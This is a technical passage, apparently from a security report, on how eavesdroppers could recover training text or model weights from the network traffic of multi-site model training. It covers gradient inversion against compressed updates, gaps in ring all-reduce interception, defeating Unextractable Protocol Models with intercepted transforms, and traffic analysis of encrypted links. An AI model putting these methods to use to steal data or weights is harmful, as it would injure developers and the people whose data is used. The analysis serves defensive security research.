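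Zhu and colleagues tested several kinds of compression against their original search attack on images. Rounding the gradient to 8-bit integers stopped the attack but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76.3 to 53.7 percent, and rounding to either of two 16-bit formats did not stop it. Pruning up to 10 percent of the gradient's entries had almost no effect on the attack, pruning 20 percent left obvious flaws in the recovered images, and pruning more made the images unrecognizable. The researchers considered pruning a practical defense because earlier research had compressed gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy, by carrying the omitted entries forward to later updates.

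*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with the stronger search attack by Geiping and colleagues. The attacker was given the image labels and the batch's normalization statistics, which an eavesdropper would often lack, so the results are close to a worst case. The recovered CIFAR-10 images were still recognizable with 90 percent of the gradient removed. Huang and colleagues concluded that a defense might have to remove at least 99.9 percent. Removing that much reduced the model's accuracy from 93.4 to 83.6 percent.

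They also scored how different the recovered images looked from the originals, with higher scores meaning less alike. For single images, the average score rose from 0.19 without pruning to 0.35 with 90 percent of the gradient removed, 0.42 with 95 percent and 0.52 with 99 percent. For batches of 16, the average was 0.45 without pruning. Using batches of 16 therefore protected the images about as well as removing 95 percent of a single image's gradient, without the same loss of accuracy.

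The loss of accuracy in these tests is weak evidence about cross-site training, because Huang and colleagues discarded the small entries instead of storing them. SparseLoCo and PULSELoCo use error feedback and preserve the model's quality while sending a small fraction of the values. An operator can therefore prune heavily with little loss of quality, but this protects the data only if an attacker can no longer identify it from the remaining entries.

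### Attacks that apply the same compression

An attacker who ignores pruning and compares each candidate sentence's full gradient with the intercepted one can pick the wrong sentence. Suppose the four-number update is now a gradient from one sentence, and the eavesdropper intercepts the top-2 version, 0.61, 0, 0.28 and 0. The correct sentence produces the full gradient, with −0.17 and −0.16 in the other two positions, so its squared distance from the intercepted version is 0.0545. A wrong sentence with the gradient 0.55, 0, 0.25 and 0.02 has a squared distance of only 0.0049, so the attacker would choose it instead.

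The solution is to compare only the positions that survived. If $\hat G$ is the intercepted gradient, and the mask M has a 1 wherever $\hat G$ is nonzero and a 0 elsewhere, the attacker minimizes

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| M \odot \nabla \ell(x', y') - \hat G \right\|^2$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The correct sentence now has a distance of zero and the wrong one 0.0045. The attacker doesn't need to steal the mask, because the zeros in the message reveal it. For other kinds of compression, the attacker applies the same rule to each guess before comparing. Anyone who can decode the messages usually knows the rule already.

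Feng and colleagues repeated the single-sentence test of GRAB, their 2024 attack, on BERT with pruned gradients. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores. Model quality is the correlation between predictions and correct answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and it was 0.77 without pruning.

| Entries removed | Model quality | LAMP | GRAB without the mask | GRAB with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
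| 75% | 0.72 | 27.9 | 0.8 | 89.2 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 89.4 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 87.6 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 85.9 |

With the mask, GRAB did about as well at 99 percent pruning as on the complete gradient, where it scored 87.7. Pruning had little effect because the gradient is so large. With its embedding table frozen, BERT has about 86 million trainable weights, so 1 percent leaves 860,000 values, far more than the roughly 15,000 unknown numbers in a 20-token sentence. A defender who had tested only LAMP, or GRAB without the mask, would have concluded that pruning stops the attack.

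### A network trained to undo the compression

*Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to reconstruct private data from compressed gradients. The attacker collects text or images similar to the private data, computes their gradients with the model's current weights and compresses them as the worker would. The attacker then trains the network to predict each example from its compressed gradient and applies it to the intercepted gradient. To adapt the attack to another compression rule, the attacker only needs to prepare new training examples and retrain the network.

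On single sentences from the same dataset Feng and colleagues used, the network's ROUGE-1 score was 65.2 without compression, 69.9 with only the signs and 60.1 with 99 percent pruning. TAG, an earlier search attack that Wu and colleagues adjusted for each defense, scored 51.2, 8.8 and 43.3 in the same three cases. Training the network used 8,551 sentences and took about three hours on one GPU.

The network might partly be producing sentences that are typical of its training data. To check how much it depends on this, Wu and colleagues trained another version on words drawn at random according to their frequency, instead of real sentences. It still scored 49.1 on the signs and 35.7 on the pruned gradients, so a good part of the recovered text must come from the gradient.

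Compression helped one attack. On 16-token sequences from Wikipedia, TAG recovered 74 percent of the tokens from the full gradient and all of them from the signs alone. Wu and colleagues say that, by luck, matching signs was a better goal for the search than matching exact values. In the other text experiment, the same attack recovered only 1.6 percent of tokens from the signs. The measured protection from compression can therefore depend on a detail of the attack.

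The text experiments covered one sequence at a time, and the image experiments at most four images. Because the weights change throughout training, an eavesdropper might also have to train a new network for each step they want to attack.

### Which attacks compression does disrupt

Pruning should disrupt algebraic attacks such as DAGER more than search-based attacks, because it moves the gradient's columns out of the space that DAGER tests. In the earlier example with "cat" and "sat", the first column was 1, 3 and 5. If pruning sets the 1 to zero, the third number no longer equals twice the first plus the second. An attacker could still try TIGER, which lost little on BF16 gradients, but BF16 changes gradients far less than 4-bit rounding or 99 percent pruning does.

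Low-rank compression leaves the smallest batches exposed. Each token adds a rank-one matrix to a linear layer's gradient, so the gradient of 20 tokens has a rank of at most 20, and compression at rank 32 would reproduce it exactly. For a batch of thousands of tokens, the same compression would discard most of the directions that distinguish one token from another. This follows from the algebra, and the tests of pruning and rounding don't measure the effect.

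Error feedback is a more realistic obstacle. The intercepted message includes a remainder from earlier batches, which the eavesdropper never saw, so even the correct text wouldn't reproduce the message. The attacker could treat the remainder as another unknown, as GRAB does with dropout, but the remainder can have as many entries as the model has weights. The experiments by Huang, Wu, Feng and their colleagues all pruned gradients without carrying a remainder forward. A literature search found no later test of pruned language-model gradients than GRAB's, and no inversion attack on the compressed pseudo-gradients of Streaming DiLoCo, SparseLoCo or PULSELoCo. The high scores from single sentences therefore show that compression can fail to prevent a leak, but they don't establish that an attacker could read the traffic of a large run.

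### The limit that compression does set

A message can't contain more information than it has bits. Suppose a worker training a 12-billion-parameter model sends 1 percent of the entries in its update, at 2 bits each. Even with perfectly efficient coding of the positions, the message takes up about 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes. If the update is an ordinary gradient on a batch of 4 million tokens, the message still has 18 times as many bits as the batch's text.

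For a pseudo-gradient that covers 250 million tokens, the text stored as a list of tokens takes about 4.3 billion bits, more than three times the size of the message. An attacker could recover all of the text only by relying heavily on how predictable language is. At 4 bits per weight, the message would be 11 times the size of the text, so its size would not limit how much of the text an attacker could recover.

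This limit applies to the text of a round as a whole and doesn't protect any particular document. An eavesdropper can still try membership inference on the entries that survive compression. If compression keeps 1 percent of the entries, the similarity expected by chance rises from about 0.00001 to 0.0001. That is still far below the earlier estimate of 0.045 for a sequence in a batch of 488, though similar texts would narrow the gap.

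Compression does not guarantee that a single document stays private. Rounding and top-k are normally deterministic, so the same text, remainder and weights always produce the same message, and neither method limits how much one text can change that message. The only evidence of protection is that particular attacks failed, and the level of pruning that appeared safe rose from just over 20 percent in 2019 to 99.9 percent in 2021.

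## Whether sharding and missed traffic limit the leak

An eavesdropper must intercept every update to keep an exact copy of the shared weights. A real tap might record only one direction of one link, with gaps. How much it misses depends on how the updates travel between the sites.

### One link of a ring all-reduce

Many training systems combine updates by passing them around a ring, in which each site sends only to the next and the last sends to the first. *Horovod* (2018) describes a training library that adopted this method in place of central servers. According to *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), NCCL uses a ring by default to combine gradients. The bandwidth estimates in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* are also based on a ring between data centers.

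Suppose sites A, B, C and D form a ring in that order. Each divides its update into four chunks, here one number each.

| Site | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Chunk 3 | Chunk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

In the first phase, each site adds its own number to the chunk it receives and passes the result on. After three steps, every site holds one finished sum. In the second phase, the finished sums travel around the ring and replace the older numbers. The link from A to B carries six messages:

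| Step | Chunk | Sites included | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | D, A | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | C, D, A | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | All four | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | All four | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | All four | 10 |

An eavesdropper on this link gets the finished sums for chunks 1, 2 and 4, and can divide them by four to get the averages. For chunk 3, they see the partial sum, 7, instead of the finished sum, 12, because B is the last site to add to that chunk and A never has to send B the result.

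Each of K sites sends 2(K − 1)/K times the size of one update, according to the formula in *The Life of a Token* (2026). With four sites and a 12-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, each site sends 36 gigabytes, half of it partial sums and half finished sums. One direction of one link carries all but one of the K finished chunks of the update. The remaining chunk crosses the link as a partial sum that lacks only the receiving site's contribution. With two sites, each direction carries finished sums for half of the update and only the sender's own numbers for the other half.

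A second tap can supply the missing chunk. The link from B to C carries the finished chunk 3 but lacks chunk 4, so an attacker who taps both of B's links, perhaps where they enter the building, gets every average. Bhardwaj and colleagues copied traffic from two machines in their backup system for the same reason.

With only one tap, the eavesdropper has to guess what B contributed to chunk 3. Workers' pseudo-gradients tend to point in almost unrelated directions, so the best guess is zero. If the pseudo-gradients are also equally large, the error with $K$ sites is $1/\sqrt{K}$ times the size of the true average, or 71 percent for two sites, 50 percent for four and 35 percent for eight. In tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, the workers' updates to the embedding table were often more alike, so a guess based on the other sites would do better for that table.

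The gap stays in the same part of the model if the ring never changes. DiLoCo's outer optimizer treats each weight separately, so with four sites and known starting weights, the eavesdropper can still follow three quarters of the weights exactly. An operator could move the gap by changing the order of the sites between rounds. The pseudo-code in *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025) takes that order as an input and uses each site's position to choose which chunk it sends at each step. With changing positions, every weight in the eavesdropper's copy would eventually lack some contributions.

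The missing quarter would likely be many small pieces scattered through the model rather than one block of layers. *Demystifying NCCL* describes the library's ring all-reduce as a loop, with a separate sequence of sends around the ring in each iteration. A large update takes many iterations.

### Separate updates and central synchronizers

A ring can also carry the sites' updates without adding them up, in a procedure called an all-gather. This suits top-k compression, because different sites send different positions and the sums would grow longer at every step. The link from A to B carries A's complete update, then D's, then C's. B's update never crosses that link, because B already has it. The eavesdropper's average is therefore wrong for every weight, not just for a quarter of them. But the eavesdropper gets three separate updates, which are more useful than a sum for recovering training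 data.

With a central synchronizer, the direction of the tap matters most, because only the traffic to a site carries the whole merged result.

| Exchange between four sites | What one direction of one link carries |
|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | The finished average for three quarters of the weights; for the rest, a sum without one site |
| Ring all-gather | Three of the four separate updates, for all weights |
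| Synchronizer to site | The complete merged model or update |
| Site to synchronizer | Only that site's weights or update |

### Splitting traffic over several paths

An operator can also spread the traffic between two sites over parallel fibers or different routes. Suppose the traffic is split evenly across four paths and the attacker taps one. If the same weights always take the same path, the attacker gets every update for a quarter of the weights. If they also have the correct starting values for those weights, they can copy that quarter of the model exactly.

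If the operator instead assigns updates to paths at random in each round, the attacker intercepts about a quarter of the updates for every weight. Since each missed update leaves a lasting error, every weight in the attacker's copy would be wrong.

When the traffic contains the weights themselves, fixed paths protect them better than random paths, whereas the reverse is true for updates. With fixed paths, the attacker never sees the other three quarters of the weights. With random paths, they see a random quarter in each round, and the share they have never seen falls to about 6 percent after ten rounds and 1 percent after 16. Neither method helps if the paths meet at the tapped point, as they may near the site.

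### Gaps in time

Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo send the model one fragment at a time, so a short gap in the recording leaves out only part of the model. The missing part depends on how the developers choose the fragments. In one scheme, each fragment contains layers spaced through the model. With six layers and three fragments, for example, layers 1 and 4 form one fragment, 2 and 5 another, and 3 and 6 the last.

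For its main experiments, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* instead divides the model into individual matrices. It assigns them from largest to smallest, each to whichever fragment is smallest so far. An eavesdropper who misses one fragment could then lack single matrices from many layers. The embedding table forms a much larger fragment of its own, and the model cannot process its input without it.

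How the model is divided into fragments has little effect on its performance after training. On a model with 2 billion weights, three ways of forming fragments gave average text scores between 54.4 and 55.4. An operator could therefore choose fragments to limit what an interceptor learns. The benefit would be small if the messages contain weights, because a fragment the interceptor missed is sent again in the next cycle, 24 steps later in these experiments.

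### Why pieces from different moments can fit together

An eavesdropper who records weights over a full cycle has fragments of different ages, but the training method is designed to work with such mixtures. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a worker overwrites one fragment at a time while it trains the rest, so its own model always combines fragments last synchronized at different steps. A worker that returns after a failure may continue with weights and optimizer state up to 24 steps old.

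These delays did little harm. The developers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which repeatedly forced workers to rejoin with old weights. A model with 5 billion weights had the same average text score, 69.8, with and without the failures. Douillard and colleagues also let two workers in Streaming DiLoCo apply the same update at different steps, and training held up very well when the second worker's delay stayed below five steps.

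In these tests, training continued after each delay and could correct the mismatch, but an eavesdropper's copy isn't corrected unless they train it themselves. Still, pieces from a few steps apart should fit together well, especially near the end of a run, when the learning rate is usually low. If a weight moves by about 0.00004 per step, it can move by at most about 0.001 in 24 steps.

Pieces captured much further apart in time may not fit together. Long and colleagues point out that weights change drastically in early training, so old pieces soon become useless. The weights stop changing once training has finished, so an attacker can then collect them at any pace.

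### What an incomplete model is worth

The value of a partial copy depends on which weights are missing as well as how many. Because each layer only adds to its input, a model can still run if one whole layer is missing. For example, if a value enters as 10, one layer adds 2 and the next adds 1, the result is 13, or 12 without the second layer. But if every matrix is missing a scattered quarter of its entries, every layer computes something wrong.

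Missed traffic matters less when the run fine-tunes a public model, because an eavesdropper can fill the gaps with the public weights. Those parts of the copy would lack the effects of the private training, but they would still work with the recovered parts if that training had not changed the model too much.

If there is no public model, the attacker can keep the captured weights fixed and train the missing ones. Long and colleagues propose measuring how much an attacker saves this way with the excludability ratio:

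$$\text{excludability ratio} = \frac{\text{computation to obtain an equivalent model}}{\text{computation to train the original from scratch}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the stolen material is almost as good as the finished model, and a ratio near 1 means it saves the attacker almost nothing. The researchers measure the ratio only for a model whose pieces are all present but do not fit together, not for a model with missing layers.

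They argue that a ratio above 0.1 would probably put the model out of reach for individuals and small coalitions. That threshold is less reassuring against a rival company or a government, because an attacker who can already afford to train the model might welcome a saving of 40 percent.

### How Unextractable Protocol Models keep pieces apart

Long and colleagues' method, Unextractable Protocol Models, uses sharding to make stolen pieces of a model hard to reassemble. It is meant for pipelines run by volunteers, where each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers. A participant could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new identities. To prevent this from yielding a usable model, the method changes the stages regularly so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together.

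Let V be the last matrix of one stage and U the first matrix of the next. The two stages together multiply their input by VU. The first stage generates a random invertible matrix T, and the stages replace their matrices with

$$V' = VT, \qquad U' = T^{-1}U$$

The product V′U′ equals VU, because T and its inverse cancel. In a small example:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad U=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad T=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

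$$V'=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad U'=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad VU=V'U'=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

An attacker who combines the old V with the new U′ gets something quite different:

$$VU'=\begin{pmatrix}0&-4\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

After each change, both stages discard T. An attacker who wants to align a stage with a neighboring stage captured later needs the product of all the transforms applied at their boundary in between, called the bridge matrix. A participant sees only the transforms applied while it held a stage. New participants must also wait through two changes before they receive a stage, so they cannot collect neighboring stages at consecutive changes.

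Suppose an attacker controls 0.1 percent of the machines, and the run has ten stages with ten copies of each. Without the transforms, the attacker would almost certainly collect every stage within 10,000 periods. With them, it would need to collect all ten stages within three consecutive periods, and by the paper's approximation, the chance of that is about six in a trillion. The estimate assumes that the system assigns machines at random and that the attacker stays a small minority.

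### The cost of the transforms and of undoing them

The transforms barely affected training. Long and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens and changed the stages every 100 steps. The changes added 1.6 percent to training time and less than 1 percent to memory use. With orthogonal transforms, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them, the final error was within 0.01 of normal training at all three sizes. The experiments ran on single machines, so they did not test the method over real long-distance links.

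The method also restricts the choice of optimizer. AdamW keeps an average of squared gradients, which can't be transformed correctly because squaring removes the signs. The researchers instead used Muon, whose single running average can be transformed along with the weights. An operator training with AdamW, as in DiLoCo, would have to switch optimizers to use the method.

To measure how much training the repair would take, the researchers treated every layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and combined layers from different transforms. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. When they trained it on web text, reaching a perplexity of 20, close to the original model's 19, took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80 percent. The captured weights therefore saved the attacker some training,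 but less for the lower perplexity target.

Repair might take less compute for a pipeline between a few sites. The test made every boundary between layers inconsistent, while a pipeline over four sites has only three boundaries. The attacker could also keep the stolen weights fixed and train one bridge matrix per boundary. At this model's width of 2,048, each matrix has about 4.2 million entries, far fewer than the model's billion weights. The 60 percent figure comes from fine-tuning the stitched weights, so we can infer little from it about an attack that trains only the bridge matrices.

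### An eavesdropper who reads the transforms

The method gives little protection against someone who can read the messages between stages. One stage generates T and sends it to the next, so T crosses the same link as the activations. In the example above, an eavesdropper who has the old V, the new U′ and the intercepted T can calculate

$$V\,T\,U' = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

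If the stages have changed several times, the eavesdropper multiplies the intercepted transforms to get the correct bridge matrix. The multiplication takes almost no computation compared with retraining.

The eavesdropper still has to obtain the stages. Normal pipeline traffic contains activations, not weights, but an operator might send a copy of a stage to each new participant. An eavesdropper who intercepted such copies at different times would face the same mismatch as a dishonest participant and could use the recorded transforms to remove it.

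If the eavesdropper misses one transform, the bridge matrix contains an unknown random factor, T. They could try to calculate T from activations, because the same input produces activations X before the missed transform and XT after it. With enough different tokens, this determines T. But training rarely sends the same text through the pipeline twice, and the weights would have changed by the second pass, so the result would be approximate at best.

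The transforms would also make it harder to train a copy of a stage from its recorded inputs and outputs. Each time the transforms change, the same text produces different activations, so recordings from before and after the change describe different functions. But an eavesdropper who had the transforms could convert all the recordings to one set of coordinates.

Long and colleagues assume secure, authenticated communication between machines in their analysis and do not claim to stop this attacker. An operator who uses the method across sites therefore still needs to encrypt the links. With the transforms encrypted, the method can protect against an attacker who breaks into the sites one after another and copies a different stage each time.

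## What encrypted synchronization traffic still shows

If an operator encrypts every link between its sites with a sound method and keeps the keys secret, an eavesdropper can't read weights, updates or training text. They can still record how much data the sites send, when, and in which direction. Traffic analysis uses these records to infer what the sites are doing.

### What each kind of encryption leaves visible

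Networks need some readable information to deliver data. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) lists addresses, packet lengths and timestamps among the details that encryption protocols cannot hide. How much an observer can see depends on where the operator encrypts the traffic.

| Where the operator encrypts | What a tap on the link still shows |
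|---|---|
| Application: each program encrypts its own connections, for example with TLS | Addresses of individual machines; volume, timing and direction of each connection |
| Network: a gateway at each site encrypts everything it sends to the other site | Addresses of the gateways; size, timing and direction of packets |
| Link: the equipment at each end of a cable encrypts every frame (the link's unit of data) | Addresses of that equipment; size, timing and direction of frames |

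Traffic encrypted in the application reveals the most, because the number of visible addresses suggests how many machines take part. A gateway obscures that number by merging the machines' traffic into one stream.

Some optical equipment encrypts the whole signal, including the filler it sends when there is no data. A tap on the fiber shows the same steady stream whether or not a training run is under way, so an eavesdropper learns almost nothing.

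### Recognizing training runs from flow records

Cloud companies already analyze training traffic without reading its contents. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe a tool that diagnoses slow training jobs for customers who keep their settings private. Network switches supply a record of each flow of data, with its start time, source, destination, size and duration. The tool then works in three steps:

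1. It groups GPUs that exchange data with each other into jobs.
2. For each pair of GPUs, it uses the gaps between flows to find the training steps, then compares the flow sizes within a step. Pipeline flows are all the same size, while data-parallel flows come in several sizes.
3. It marks the end of each training step where a burst of data-parallel traffic ends.

The tool separated all 19 jobs in a cluster of 2,880 GPUs using one minute of records. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly classified every communicating pair as data-parallel or pipeline. In a separate test, its timeline of a job differed by at most 0.3 percent from the one recorded by software on the machines.

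Jiang and colleagues collected records inside the cluster, saw the address of each GPU and knew which GPUs shared a machine. An outsider tapping an encrypted tunnel between sites would see only the combined traffic, but its regular rhythm should still be visible. In simulations of language-model training, *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) found periodic exchanges with many flows of equal size, some carrying gigabytes of data.

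A literature search found no measurements of encrypted traffic between data centers training one model together. The estimates of size, compute and progress below are therefore inferences from how the training methods work.

### Estimating the size of the model

Suppose two sites send each other 24 gigabytes every 200 seconds for 30 days. If each exchange covers the whole model once, and V is the volume in bytes and b the number of bits per weight, the number of weights is

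$$N = \frac{8V}{b}$$

The 24 gigabytes could represent 6 billion weights at 32 bits each, 12 billion at 16, 24 billion at 8, or 48 billion at 4. Packet headers and encryption add a little to the volume, but the error they introduce is far smaller than the eightfold uncertainty from not knowing the precision.

The eavesdropper also has to know how the sites combine their updates. In a ring all-reduce between four sites, each site would send 36 gigabytes to synchronize a 24-gigabyte update. An eavesdropper who mistook the 36 gigabytes for a single copy of the update would estimate that the model has 18 billion 16-bit weights instead of 12 billion. Counting the sites that exchange data at the same time helps avoid this mistake.

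Published versions of DiLoCo have used both 16 and 4 bits for pseudo-gradients, so they only partly narrow the choice of precision. An eavesdropper can learn more when a worker rejoins the run, because the worker receives a copy of the optimizer's state along with the weights. At 16 bits per number, this copy is 72 gigabytes for a model with 12 billion weights and 288 gigabytes for one with 48 billion. The size of a single copy could therefore show whether the regular messages use 16 or 4 bits, if the eavesdropper is right about the copy's precision.

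Fragment sizes are another clue to the model's architecture. Suppose the sites divide the update into 24 fragments, of which one is 2.15 gigabytes and the others average 0.95 gigabytes. If the large fragment returns once per cycle, it is probably the embedding table, which Decoupled DiLoCo keeps in its own fragment. The number of weights in this table is the vocabulary size times the model's width. For a tokenizer with 262,144 entries, the fragment's size implies a width of 4,096 at 16 bits or 8,192 at 8 bits. The number of weights in a standard transformer layer is about 12 times the square of the width, so the eavesdropper can also estimate the number of layers.

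The electricity supply at each site limits how many chips it can run. If each site can supply 1.4 megawatts and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a site can run at most 1,000 chips. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the two sites can perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which gives the number of tokens in the last column.

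| Bits per weight | Weights | Width | Layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 billion | 2,048 | 109 | 58 trillion |
| 16 | 12 billion | 4,096 | 54 | 29 trillion |
| 8 | 24 billion | 8,192 | 27 | 14 trillion |
| 4 | 48 billion | 16,384 | 14 | 7 trillion |

The first row describes an unusually deep and narrow model, and the last an unusually shallow and wide one. The second row looks most like a normal language model, though the third is possible. The estimate would fail for mixture-of-experts models because they do not follow the rule about weights per layer.

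Compression can make an eavesdropper's estimate of a model's size far too low. Suppose a 150-megabyte message contains 1 percent of an update to 12 billion weights. An eavesdropper who mistook it for a complete update at 16 bits per weight would estimate 75 million weights. Backups, copied datasets and other runs on the same link push the estimate too high, because they add traffic unrelated to the model.

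Some compression also makes the length of a message depend on its contents. PULSELoCo sends only the changes large enough to alter a weight's 16-bit value. Its messages should therefore shrink when the developer lowers the learning rate, and encryption would not hide this change in length. Formats that send every weight at a fixed precision produce messages of the same length regardless of their contents.

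### Step time and total compute

The interval between synchronization rounds gives an upper limit on the length of a training step, because the workers take at least one step per round. For the two sites in the example, this limit is 200 seconds. Published numbers of local steps per round imply much shorter steps. Each step would take 6.7 seconds with 30 local steps per round, 2 seconds with 100, and 0.4 seconds with 500.

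These figures assume that the chips keep working during the transfer. If they instead wait the 38 seconds it takes on a 5 Gbps link, 500 steps must run in the remaining 162 seconds, at 0.32 seconds each. The eavesdropper cannot tell from the traffic volume alone whether the chips are waiting.

The compute estimate helps choose between these step times. At the assumed speed, two sites training a model with 12 billion weights would process about 2.2 billion tokens in 200 seconds. That is 74 million tokens per step with 30 steps per round, or 4.4 million with 500. Developers often use batches of a few million tokens, so 500 steps per round is more plausible.

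Decoupled DiLoCo's traffic can reveal the step time more directly, because the time between fragments equaled the step time in the main experiments. If the synchronizer is at another site, the small counters that workers send it after every step could reveal the step time even when the fragments overlap.

The eavesdropper can estimate total compute from the number of chips, their useful speed and the time they spend training. The power supply gives only an upper limit on the number of chips, because some may be idle or working on something else. Useful speed varies with the chip, the model and the software. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it would still distinguish a small experiment from one of the largest training runs.

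### Failures, restarts and the end of pre-training

Pauses can provide a separate estimate of the number of chips. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses this to calculate a rate of about one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 2,000 chips would fail about once every 25 hours, or 29 times in 30 days.

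An eavesdropper who counted 29 recoveries could reverse the calculation and estimate 2,000 chips. Chance alone would make such a count vary by about a fifth. Failure rates also differ between chips and data centers, and operators pause runs for maintenance or to change the training data. Some failures would cause no visible pause because the operator replaced the failed machine with a local spare.

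If one site failed during a Decoupled DiLoCo run, its link would go quiet while the other sites kept exchanging data. Its return would be easy to recognize, because the site would receive a large one-way transfer containing a copy of the model before regular exchanges resumed. If all sites paused at once, the operator more likely stopped the whole run, though a network failure could also be the cause.

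Switching to reinforcement learning would change the traffic pattern more permanently. Pre-training with pseudo-gradients sends similar amounts of data in both directions at regular intervals. If the operator then uses several sites to generate text for reinforcement learning, one site sends out new weights and the others return much smaller text files.

These messages can also reveal the model's size. If the operator used Miahi and Belilovsky's system, an eavesdropper might see a 14-gigabyte checkpoint after every 50 or so patches, each much smaller. They could recognize the pattern and, assuming 16 bits per weight, calculate that the model had 7 billion weights. But if an operator does all its reinforcement learning at one site, the long-distance traffic would stop, as it would if the run had finished or been canceled.

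### FLARE and architectures identified over Wi-Fi

Experiments with real encrypted traffic have mostly used small devices in federated learning. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried to use a device's Wi-Fi traffic to identify the type of neural network it was training. The clients were a laptop, a MacBook and a Jetson Orin (a small computer with its own GPU). The eavesdropper recorded the size, direction and timing of packets at the Wi-Fi access point in windows of 250 to 300 seconds.

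The task was to recognize convolutional networks (CNNs), which are common in image recognition, and recurrent networks (RNNs), which process a sequence one item at a time. The CNNs included ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, and were trained on five image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The RNNs were trained on motion-sensor readings, heart signals and sunspot counts.

One classifier used broad statistics such as packets per second, and another used details such as how often each packet length occurred. A third program combined their predictions. The researchers scored the results with F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. When the classifiers had been trained on all the architectures in the test, the score was 0.992 for recognizing CNNs and 0.980 for RNNs. When the test included architectures missing from the training data, the scores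 fell to about 0.91 and 0.88.

Shuvo and colleagues say the combination helps in both settings. But with unfamiliar architectures, a version that used only the broad statistics scored slightly higher, at 0.93 for CNNs and 0.92 for RNNs. The differences are within the variation between test runs, so they give little reason to prefer either version.

The test also did not separate the effects of architecture and data. The CNNs trained on images and the RNNs on sequences, so the classifiers may have relied on differences in model size, dataset or training time. That might not matter to an eavesdropper if the same combinations appeared in practice. Architectures within a family, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were much harder to tell apart.

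### FLINT and 5G scheduling signals

*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) attempted a similar attack on a 5G network, where an outside observer can't see individual packets. The base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that tell each device when to send or receive and how much data, and a radio receiver can decode them without joining the network. The researchers added transformers to the two earlier families and trained several variants of each on a test network with three clients.

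Devices change their temporary identifiers when they reconnect, so the eavesdropper first had to work out which identifiers belonged to the same device. Two identifiers active at the same time could not. Among the remaining pairs, FLINT favored those in which one identifier started soon after the other ended. In a recording of about ten minutes, it assigned all eight identifiers to the correct three devices.

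FLINT then filled in scheduling messages that the receiver had probably missed. It measured how traffic activity was spread over short and long periods, how regularly the rounds repeated, and how each round differed from the one before. With 300-second windows, its average F1 score was 0.930. RNNs were easiest to recognize, at 0.978, followed by transformers at 0.918 and CNNs at 0.895.

FLARE's simple statistics, adapted to the 5G signals, scored 0.834. Shuvo and colleagues conclude that these statistics are too coarse when different families send similar amounts of data. The statistics still contain much of the useful information, because random guessing among three equally common families would score only about 0.33. Filling in the missing messages raised the score to 0.877, so part of FLINT's advantage came from repairing the recording.

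FLINT was much worse at detecting unfamiliar traffic. It rejected as unknown only 11.1 percent of the windows from models or activities outside the three families, and assigned the rest to one of the families. Someone monitoring ordinary 5G traffic therefore could not trust its label without other evidence that the device was training a model from one of those families.

Neither experiment gives much evidence of how accurate an attack on a large training run would be. A wireless client usually trains one small model, sends nothing while it computes, and then sends an update of a few megabytes. A data center link combines the traffic of thousands of chips, and fragments can keep it busy throughout a round. The eavesdropper would probably assume that a large language model is a transformer, and would care more about its size and training progress than its architecture.

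The data center link is in some ways the easier target, because it has no radio interference and a run that lasts for weeks gives the eavesdropper thousands of rounds to compare. The wireless experiments are good evidence that encrypted training traffic still contains useful patterns, but weak evidence of what those patterns would reveal between data centers.

### The cost of hiding the pattern

Liu and colleagues argue that some leakage is inevitable when a system gives priority to efficiency. Their theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that an observer gains about which of two activities is taking place:

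$$I \geq \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{\rho\,(\Delta-2LC)}{2}\right)^2$$

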